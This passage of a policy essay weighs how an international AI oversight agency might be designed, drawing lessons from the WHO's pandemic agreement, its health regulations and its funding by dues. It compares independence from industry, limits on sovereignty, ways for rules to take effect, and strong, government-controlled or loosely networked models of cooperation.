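It is harder to draw on companies' knowledge without letting them steer the agency. Before governments created the UN AI Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which the 15 to 20 experts in charge would have no current ties to industry or government. Each working group, also of 15 to 20 people, could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would give advice through a separate council. The UN did not adopt this separation, and the Panel's 40 members include a research director at Meta.

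The proposal would give companies less influence and governments more. A council of 40 states would approve the final report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues thought this would make governments more likely to act on the report. But a panel that feared interference from companies might have to negotiate its findings with the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

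Strict rules would slow recruitment and leave the agency with less inside knowledge. AI companies would probably object, and so might governments that regard them as national assets. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) rejects the idea that companies will regulate themselves. Its signatories include Gro Harlem Brundtland, the former WHO head who spoke out during SARS, and both co-chairs of the UN AI Panel.

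### State early and plainly what the agency cannot order

The WHO's negotiators were warned early that sovereignty would be a concern. At their first public hearings in 2022, some participants wanted a purely advisory agreement so that countries could keep their own policies, while others wanted enforcement, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Sovereignty Implications of a Pandemic Instrument* (2022). A later draft included a clause protecting sovereignty, which ESWI's *Finalising the WHO Pandemic Agreement for a safer future* cites to counter misinformation. Medical Xpress (May 2024) quoted the WHO's Michael Ryan calling international cooperation "an absolute expression and definition of your sovereignty". His argument is reasonable, but a short list of things the WHO could not do might have reassured worried voters more.

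The final agreement has such a list, in Article 22, but it did not persuade the firmest opponents. Three days after the Assembly adopted the agreement, Johnson (2025) wrote in *Newly Adopted WHO Pandemic Pact Is a Step Toward ‘Global Surveillance Superstate’* that it authorised lockdowns and mask mandates. An earlier list might have reached undecided people, though nobody has tested this. The WHO could not easily have offered one for its health rules in 2022 or 2023, because governments were still considering a proposal to make its recommendations binding. The founders of an AI agency could avoid this problem by agreeing on its limits before negotiating the rest.

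Limiting an agency's legal powers also does not satisfy every critic. *Internationalists Want WHO to Have Power Beyond Mere Guidance* (2026) argues that the WHO had great influence over governments and companies during COVID-19 even though it could not give them orders. An AI agency's safety tests could have similar influence if insurers or large customers required them.

An advisory agency can easily promise to respect national sovereignty. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, has already promised that regulation would stay "in sovereign jurisdictions". PJ Media's *The UN Wants to Control Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, quotes this and dismisses it with a joke about a fox and a henhouse.

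An inspectorate could not honestly make Gill's promise. It would have to list its powers as well as their limits. For example, it might be allowed to enter data centres above a certain size and pause a training run for 30 days, but not to fine companies or publish their code. The list could become a problem if AI developed unexpectedly, because adding a power later would look like breaking a promise. People who fear catastrophe from AI would therefore object to a short list. MIRI's draft treaty even recognises a right to make narrow cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence, so critics of such a treaty could point to a real threat to sovereignty.

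### Choose between silence and ratification

The amended International Health Regulations took effect in most countries less than 16 months after the Assembly adopted them, because they apply automatically unless a government rejects them. Governments adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025 but still cannot ratify it, because its annex is unfinished.

Delay could do more damage to AI rules. Many proposals apply only to models trained with computation above a set threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer could stay under a two-year-old threshold while training a model that would have needed ten times that much computation when the threshold was set. Even in 16 months, the computation needed would fall by a factor of four to five.

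But updating rules quickly can provoke political opposition. Thakur's *WHO Pandemic Accords Are Badly Flawed* presents the health rules as the product of a consensus among "technocratic elites" that faces a popular revolt. Rules that take effect unless states object invite this complaint, which would carry more weight if the rules could stop a company's work. One alternative is to follow the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which asks states only to report where they depart from its standards, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026).

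| Method | Example | How a new rule takes effect | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Pandemic agreement | Enough states ratify it | Leaves that state out |
| Silence | Health Regulations | It binds states that do not reject it in time | Leaves that state under the old rules |
| Reported differences | ICAO standards | States follow it or report that they do not | Shows other states where that one differs |
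| Veto by leading states | MIRI's draft treaty | The technical body updates it | Stops the change for everyone, if the refusal comes from the United States or China |

MIRI's method is the fastest because the technical body's head could change an important limit immediately in an emergency. The change could last up to 30 days without approval from the United States and China. Other countries would have no veto unless they joined the treaty's executive council, so many would probably object.

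A reasonable compromise would be to require ratification for the agency's powers but let technical updates bind any country that does not opt out. The treaty could, for example, let the agency lower a computing limit by up to a factor of ten without a new ratification, so legislators would know how far the limit could fall when they approved the treaty. Sovereignty campaigners might still object to any rule that changes without a vote, and companies would dislike limits that could change while they were planning a new model. The compromise also would not help if the United States opted out of an update, because the old limit would still apply to most of the world's AI computing.

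### The case for a strong agency with secure dues

AI systems built in one country can harm people elsewhere, who cannot vote in that country or inspect the systems. Supporters of a strong agency argue that only a body with members from all regions can represent these people, and that it needs an income its members cannot easily cut off. Curl makes the case for secure income most directly, arguing that an AI agency is likely to make decisions that upset either the United States or China because the two are rivals.

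The Völkerrechtsblog article calls for a treaty organisation to set binding standards for AI and monitor compliance, arguing that governments need one just as they needed the WHO for health and the IAEA for nuclear safety. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, also cite nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that the world has governed before. Inspection may be technically feasible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of the most advanced AI.

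The WHO is good evidence that almost every government will join a global agency, but weak evidence that such an agency can enforce anything. The IAEA is a closer precedent for inspection. The WHO's record supports funding an agency through dues, and ASPHER's *How WHO Functions in a Fragmented World* (2026), from an association of public-health schools, also says that higher dues reduce the risks of earmarking. But members may not pay the dues they legally owe. Yeo (2026) told a congressional hearing in April that the United States had paid none of its dues to the UN's regular budget in 2025 and owed more than $2 billion, or 95% of all the arrears. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was 15% smaller than the year before, with 19% fewer staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

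Chesterman and Hall suggest that a coalition of countries such as Britain, India, Japan and Singapore start the agency without waiting for the United States and China. If the United States refused to take part, the agency could still do most of the work they list, such as collecting evidence and training regulators, but it could not inspect American laboratories. Their plan is realistic largely because the agency would be weaker than the comparison with nuclear inspectors suggests.

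### The case for control by governments

Supporters of government control through funding and consent can argue that someone must be able to restrain an international agency, and that an elected government answers to its voters in a way the agency does not. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, presented at a hearing, Schaefer (2026) called withholding money the most effective way to impose reforms on a resistant organisation. The main example is the Helms–Biden law, under which the United States tied payment of its UN debts to lower dues and better management. The Heritage Foundation (2026) applies similar reasoning to grants, objecting to $1.8 billion in American aid for the UN's humanitarian office because, without conditions, the office could pass money to bodies the administration opposes.

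The WHO's experience gives this position some support. After the United States withdrew, the WHO made deep cuts to senior management and staff, which years of criticism had not achieved. But Schaefer wrote in 2025 that it was a mystery why the WHO had not offered changes to win the United States back. A government that has already stopped paying and left has little more to withhold. Schaefer also criticises the Trump administration for leaving many organisations unsure whether they would be paid, which weakens American influence over them.

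Uncertain funding would be particularly hard for an inspectorate to manage. Over a decade, American contributions to the WHO ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. An agency whose income varied that much could hardly train and keep inspectors. China could withhold its dues just as the United States could, so a finding that annoyed both could put 42% of the agency's dues at risk under the UN scale. The threat of losing money can force an agency to improve its accounts, but it can also persuade it to drop a finding.

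This position does not rule out inspection. Schaefer notes that the administration asked Congress to fund the IAEA and the body that inspects chemical weapons sites while it was leaving the WHO. The administration might also accept an AI inspectorate if it thought the inspectorate would mainly check on China.

Government control also gives the public only an indirect say. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly would address a gap in the WHO's accountability, but whoever funded it could gain influence over the questions it discussed.

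### The case for looser cooperation

A loose network has no common budget that one country could cut off and no assembly that could outvote that country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single agency. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum of governments and experts. Chesterman and Hall thought the proposal better than nothing but criticised it for leaving out the UN.

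*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, opposes the UN's plan to help every country acquire some AI of its own, including a fund that Guterres announced in July. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg argues that countries would waste money copying technology that already exists. He prefers a coalition of trusted partners called Pax Silica, in which one country might supply minerals and another computing power. His argument is about economic development and leaves open who should check whether the partners' AI is safe.

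Cooperation of this kind would avoid the WHO's dependence on a few large funders, but it would still face the problem the WHO had in January 2020, when it needed information it had no right to demand. Curl adds that the network of national AI institutes has no formal procedures for coordination, so it works best among countries that already cooperate.

A network could have stronger powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which national institutes would audit the largest AI projects and could pause them if the risks were unacceptable. Each institute would presumably still depend on its own government for money, and a government that wanted its companies to stay ahead could cut its institute's budget or replace the director. The treaty would have to protect the institutes from their own governments, which would reopen the dispute over sovereignty that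 a loose network was supposed to avoid.

Countries outside an American-led coalition could also turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping presented as an answer to the call of the "Global South", Xinhua reported. If the two groups adopted different safety tests, companies might have to pass both, or governments might compete for them by adopting the easier one.
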